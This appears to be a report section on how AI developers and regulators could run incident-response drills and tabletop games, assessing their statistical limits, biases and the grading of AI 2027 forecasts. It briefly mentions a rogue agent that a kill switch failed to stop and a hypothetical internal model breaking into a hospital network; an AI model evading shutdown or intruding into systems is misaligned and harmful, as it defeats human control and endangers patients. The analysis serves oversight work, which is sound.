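CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, names incident response as one of three key capacities the US government needs to manage AI risks. It reasons that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government is catching up. A government could build some of that capacity by requiring developers to rehearse incident response with it. Other dangerous industries already do this. American nuclear power plants, for instance, must hold a full emergency exercise every two years, which federal officials evaluate.

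A law could require a developer to file a response plan with a regulator, fix a few decisions in advance, and run regular exercises to test both. The plan is the easiest of these to require but the least informative, because a company can file a procedure nobody has tried. Proposals for a compulsory kill switch have a similar weakness. They have support from both American parties and some of the industry, according to Ya Libnan, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. A switch for a developer's own models is more realistic, but Tom's Hardware mentions a start-up that had to pause its testing after a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent, so a regulator that required a switch would want to see it tested.

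Preset triggers, which are decisions fixed in advance, reduce the time managers spend arguing. One example is OpenAI's rule of pausing if a serious alert is still unresolved after 30 minutes. The main objection to such rules is the time lost to false alarms. Suppose a company gets 40 serious alerts a year and each pause stops training for six hours. If staff can clear nine out of ten alerts in time, the company pauses four times and loses one day a year. If they can clear only one in ten, it pauses 36 times and loses nine days, and the head of research will ask for an exception. Exercises that mix real and false alerts would show the company which case applies to it before it commits to a rule.

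The exercises take up little of a large developer's staff time. If three people spend four weeks preparing a half-day session for 12 managers, the total is 66 working days, or about 0.01 per cent of the annual working time of a company with 3,000 employees. For a start-up of 30 people it would be 1 per cent, which is a reason to exempt small companies or give them a ready-made scenario. Acting on the findings can require far more resources, such as the extra computing power for OpenAI's expanded monitoring, and a company that expects such an expense may prefer not to look for faults.

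Secrecy is a more serious problem. An after-action report on the theft of weights lists ways to steal them, and a report that records a known weakness could be used against the company in court. Executives who fear either outcome will keep the notes vague or keep none. One answer is to give the regulator the full report and publish only a few figures, such as the number of findings, how many are overdue and how serious those are. The EU's Code already works this way for frameworks, since OpenAI publishes only a summary of the one it prepared under the Code.

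Too much secrecy also stops companies from learning from one another. A Freedom Bunker article traces a series of incidents at four developers to one testing contractor, whose test environments had live internet access. It says the contractor notified all four in late July, but their disclosures came out one at a time over seven weeks. The article is a weak source for the details, but if it is right about the common cause, any one of the four could have protected the others by using an exercise to question whether the contractor's test environment was really closed, and then sharing what it found.

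The hardest objection to answer is that companies would stage compulsory exercises for show. A company that chooses its own scenario can pick one it expects to handle well, and its managers can read the script in advance. Fines could make this worse, because companies would write easier exercises if they were fined for performing badly and record fewer findings if they were fined for overdue repairs. The regulator could avoid some of this by having outsiders choose the scenario and write the findings, and by penalising a company only for refusing to take part or misreporting its repairs. Outside evaluators already examine OpenAI's internal systems, so observing an exercise there would add little to their work.

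A company would find it harder to stage a good performance in a short, unannounced test than in a long exercise with a published date. The regulator could telephone the company on an ordinary night, say that one of its internal models has broken into a hospital's network, and ask the person who answers to have a harmless test copy of the model switched off. The result would be the number of minutes until the copy stops.

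## How far the results can be trusted

A single exercise can disprove a company's claim that it always stops a model within 30 minutes. The claim is false if a regulator telephones on an ordinary night and the test copy runs for another two hours. But one call isn't enough to estimate how often the staff would be that slow, or how often a real model would break into a hospital's network.

Tabletop exercises have the same limit. One good run is enough to show that a plan can fail in a particular way. A run is good if the events could really happen, the players have the information and authority that real managers would have, and the failure doesn't depend on a doubtful ruling by the facilitator. Often somebody can then confirm the fault without the game. In the password game, managers took 130 minutes because nobody knew who could order the model switched off, and anyone can check whether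 the plan names someone with that authority.

Estimating how likely the failure is takes much more evidence. Suppose managers respond too slowly in three out of four password games. The yearly chance of a real break-in followed by a slow response would then be 0.75 per cent if the chance of a break-in is 1 per cent, and 22.5 per cent if it is 30 per cent. The organisers put a break-in into every game, so the games provide no evidence about how likely a real one is. The three-in-four rate is also unreliable, because the people who design, run and play a game all influence how it turns out.

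### How a game can produce its own findings

Three people helped design the game *Intelligence Rising*, facilitated it, supplied the observations and co-wrote the article about them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that the facilitators pushed the stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. The three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They also exchanged experiences between games, so their reports of the same pattern are not independent. Because the game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, they may remember games that ended badly more readily than others.

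The facilitators' memories matter because the written records are incomplete. The team encouraged them to fill in a form after each game, describing what happened and ranking how strongly 11 themes, such as espionage and military threats, had featured. They filled in forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Before the facilitators drew up their conclusions, a co-author who had not run any games gave each of them their own forms to reread, but this could help only with the games they had recorded.

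Suppose the forms mention a military attack in 6 of the 17 games, or 35 per cent. The true figure could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of the other 26 games had an attack, to 74 per cent, if all of them did. It is probably much closer to 35 per cent than to either extreme, unless facilitators were more likely to write up dramatic games.

The players were also unrepresentative of decision-makers. Five games took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism movement, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. Half of the other 38 were for university courses, training programmes or student groups. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Players who worry about AI should be more willing than most to delay a dangerous system, so it is striking that no team delayed the final deployment over safety. But these players may also portray a chief executive as the reckless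 figure they fear.

Players also varied in how well they could play their roles. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, and doubted that confident performances were accurate. The facilitators also reported that players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. Most of the players came from Europe and the United States, so this mainly reflects what those players believe about China.

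Some findings follow from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, and they report that companies outpaced governments in most games. The players could have broken this pattern, so the result is somewhat informative, but the rules made it the default. Similarly, the facilitators conclude that nationalising an AI company is easier in China, but the rules require an American team that tries it to pass extra checks, which represent opposition from Congress or the courts. Both rules may be realistic. If so, the designers knew these things before anyone played, and the games add little evidence for them.

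The designers also made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, to show players that it might be faster than they expected. They later found the faster pace surprisingly accurate. This is some evidence for their technology tree, but not for their rules about governments.

In 2023, the team added a "policy tree" based on research into how to govern advanced AI, and it excluded the games that used this tree from its analysis. This makes the 43 remaining games easier to compare. However, one finding from those 43 is that players in government struggle to invent effective regulation, and the excluded games could show whether players do better when given a set of policies.

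Low stakes can distort results in either direction. Players can take wild risks without losing their jobs. They can also delay a product without losing revenue or disappointing customers, so a company should not be too reassured when its managers behave well in an exercise.

### What 43 games can rule out

If an event has a probability *p* of happening in each game, the chance that it never happens in *n* independent games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with never seeing the event:

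*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent games without the event | Highest compatible rate (95 per cent bound) |
|---|---|
| 4 (the games with AI companies) | 53 per cent |
| 17 (the games with a completed form) | 16 per cent |
| 43 (all the games) | 7 per cent |
| 59 | 5 per cent |
| 299 | 1 per cent |

If the 43 games were independent, teams in similar games could still delay deployment up to about 7 per cent of the time. Groups from AI companies played only four games, so they could delay in slightly more than half of all games and still, by chance, not have delayed in any of those four.

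But the games were not independent, because the same three people ran them all, with largely the same rules, for groups that mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. Statisticians make a rough correction for clustering by dividing the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of games in each cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If each facilitator ran about 14 games and *ρ* is 0.3, the 43 games contain about as much information as nine independent ones, and the bound rises from 7 per cent to nearly 30. The value of 0.3 is a guess, but any positive value raises the bound.

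The result also depends on what counts as a delay. The teams that never waited were those about to deploy a finished system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that some players paused AI development earlier, before it reached the most advanced systems, and that this often prevented a catastrophe, although they thought such caution was perhaps less realistic. Even within the game, then, "companies never slow down" overstates the finding.

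All these bounds describe how players behave, not how firms do. A team usually had two or three people, who could settle a question in minutes, whereas a real company has a board, investors, lawyers, and employees who may resign or talk to a journalist. Another thousand games would give a much better estimate of how such small teams behave, but the teams would still differ from companies in these ways.

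### Can role-play predict real decisions?

Researchers can test whether role-play resembles reality by replaying real conflicts and comparing the results with what happened. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong did this in *Role Thinking* (2011). They gave people descriptions of nine real conflicts, each with a short list of possible decisions, and asked which decision the parties had made. Random guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. Students who tried to think as the parties would were right 33 per cent of the time, and a more expert group of naval postgraduates was right 31 per cent of the time. When groups of students acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

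Avin and colleagues cite this line of research in support of their own game. Role-play doubled the accuracy of experts, which is impressive, but it was still wrong in two cases out of five. The players also chose from a list that included the right answer, which a developer in a new kind of crisis would not have. The nine conflicts were about more familiar matters, such as pay disputes and takeovers, and nobody has a comparable set of AI crises to test. Green and Armstrong are also long-standing advocates of the method, so a replication by sceptics would be valuable. For now, their results are a good reason for a developer to have people play a rival's managers instead of asking its strategy team to imagine them, but they do not justify treating one session as a forecast.

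Assigning roles can also bias players' judgement. Avin and colleagues mention research by Linda Babcock on how role-players interpret the same briefing differently. In one of her experiments, pairs of students negotiated over a damages claim from a road accident. When they learned which side they were on before reading the case, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned afterwards. An organiser who wants managers' honest reading of a test result should therefore collect it before handing out the roles.

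### Why a detailed scenario seems likely

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. A suspension after an invasion is still a suspension, so the second event cannot be more probable than the first. Yet the second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

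The invasion makes the break in relations easier to believe by giving a reason for it. Scenario writers give such reasons at every step. If the password story has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 17 per cent chance of happening. A manager who found every step convincing may think the chance is much higher.

Gerd Gigerenzer and other critics reply that people make this error much less often when they think about frequencies instead of single events. Tversky and Kahneman had found that, in one question about a health survey, the share of people who made the error fell from 65 to 25 per cent when they asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage. A facilitator could therefore ask managers in how many of 100 similar companies the password story would happen next year, instead of asking how likely it is.

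Working through several scenarios can also inflate people's probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking experts on Canada and Japan to judge the chances of various futures for those countries, only one of which could come true. After imagining the futures in detail, the experts raised so many of their estimates that the total came to well over 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among the flexible, open-minded experts he calls foxes, who otherwise forecast better than the rest. A company would probably choose people like that for a scenario team.

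Organisers can at least check that the probabilities given to mutually exclusive outcomes do not add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose managers give a 30 per cent chance that the company's first serious failure next year will be a theft of model weights, 40 per cent that it will be misuse of an internal model, 50 per cent that it will be a wrong test result, and 40 per cent that there will be no serious failure. These add up to 160 per cent, so they cannot all be right. Dividing each by 1.6 gives about 19, 25, 31 and 25 per cent, which the managers may then want to adjust.

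Other studies found benefits. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which is an improvement if their ranges were too narrow, as most people's are. In a 2013 experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, scenario planning made management students less likely to change their choice when the same outcomes were described differently. Both studies tested students' thinking in a classroom, and there is much less evidence on whether companies that use scenarios perform better. An exploratory study of British water companies and IT consultancies, published in 2001, had mixed results. Well-run companies may also be more likely to use scenarios, which would make it hard to tell whether the scenarios improved their performance.

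The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* say that the game changes some players' minds, that these changes can be big, and that it makes it easier to discuss transformative AI at work without seeming eccentric. These are impressions from during and just after the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited an evaluation of the participants by Mani and colleagues as forthcoming in an early version of their article. They still described that work, which uses surveys and interviews, as under way in the final version, published in 2025.

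Surveying players before and after an exercise would not be enough to show that their beliefs had become more accurate. A player who raises their estimate of the chance of transformative AI within ten years from 10 to 40 per cent may have learned something, or may have been swayed by a scenario in which the designers sped up progress. A fairer test would give a second group the same facts in a written briefing and later compare both groups' predictions with what happened.

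### Checking *AI 2027* against events

Readers can check a published scenario against events if it includes dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people to write *AI 2027*. They included many specific numbers, and in early 2026 they assessed their own predictions.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares 15 numerical predictions with what happened and concludes that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The score depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, which the group considers less important than what the models can do, so it averaged the results by category. Counting all 15 equally would have given a higher score, with a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

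| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85 per cent | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the next companies | Three to nine months | Zero to two months |

Some of the data behind the grades are weak. The scenario overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, because its authors did not yet know of a METR trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. When a reader pointed out how poor the data on this question are, the AI Futures Project agreed that it would very much like better estimates.

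The group used the 65 per cent figure to stretch its timeline. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then improves to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication in April 2025. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the dates later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

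By November 2026, the group had changed its forecast again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to new figures from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. The group now expects AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

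This evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of it had several plausible interpretations. But if METR is roughly right, a scenario that looked too fast in early 2026 was too slow on one of its central measures by the end of the year.

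Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake from the start. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. An exercise whose pace is based on expert opinion may therefore assume progress that is too slow.

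None of this tests the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027*. Its authors say their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, so the grades mostly measure how well those trends held up. The exercises are more relevant to people's decisions, such as whether China steals a model or a company gives up its lead. Most of those decisions come in the 2027 part of *AI 2027*, which its authors call much less grounded. They think that year's progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years, a range so wide that few outcomes would contradict it.

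Even if the part of the scenario set in 2027 came true, it would be hard to know how much the exercises contributed to its accuracy, because nobody wrote a version without them. To measure that, the authors would have needed to record their forecasts before and after each exercise.

### How to make an exercise more trustworthy

A developer can easily record predictions. Before the password game, each manager privately writes down the probability that somebody will order the model switched off within 30 minutes. Afterwards, the organisers score each manager by squaring the difference between that probability and the result, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0, so lower scores are better. If the order takes 130 minutes, a manager who said 90 per cent scores 0.81, and one who said 40 per cent scores 0.16. Over several exercises, the scores show whose judgement about the company to trust. They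 also show whether an exercise revealed anything new. If everyone predicted a failure, fixing it would have been more useful than running the game.

Predictions about the game cannot show whether it resembles reality, so managers should also predict real events, such as how long the next model's tests will take. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a public survey that asked for predictions of real events. Respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81. But they expected only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Asking only one of these questions would have made the forecasters seem generally too optimistic or too pessimistic.

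Outside adjudicators can help when designers would otherwise judge their own game. The designers would write the rules, someone else would decide what follows from the players' moves, and two more people would separately read the transcript and list the failures they saw. If their lists differ a great deal, the findings depend too much on who reads the transcript. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run AI role-plays so that everyone can compare the lessons.

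A company worried about secrets could let an outside observer of an exercise publish conclusions on the same terms as METR's assessment. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers would still have to take a lot on trust, as they do with METR's report, but they would know whether the conclusions depended heavily on material they couldn't see.

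Changing a game's rules shows which findings the designers built in. In *Intelligence Rising*, for example, a team that waits on the last turn cannot catch up, so the designers could add two more turns and see whether any teams wait. If one team in ten would wait under the old rule and half under the new one, organisers would need about 20 games with each rule to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At four and a half hours each, those 40 games would take 180 hours, nearly as much play as in all 43 published games.

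Repeating an exercise is therefore most practical with short formats. Within a few weeks, a company could have 40 managers separately play a decision game on the delay question. The players wouldn't argue with each other, but their answers would be much closer to independent, provided that they don't discuss the game. Using language models as players allows more runs, but those runs are evidence only of how the models behave. With a full tabletop exercise, three or four runs with different facilitators and players are enough to show whether a failure recurs. No company could afford the 299 runs needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent.

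Finally, organisers can publish their mistakes. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them publicly in the next. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong, so readers know roughly how much to trust new ones. A developer could keep a similar record of which failures revealed by its exercises later occurred in real incidents. The record should also include incidents that were not foreseen in any exercise, because otherwise a developer that tested only for faults it already knew about could appear to have a perfect record.
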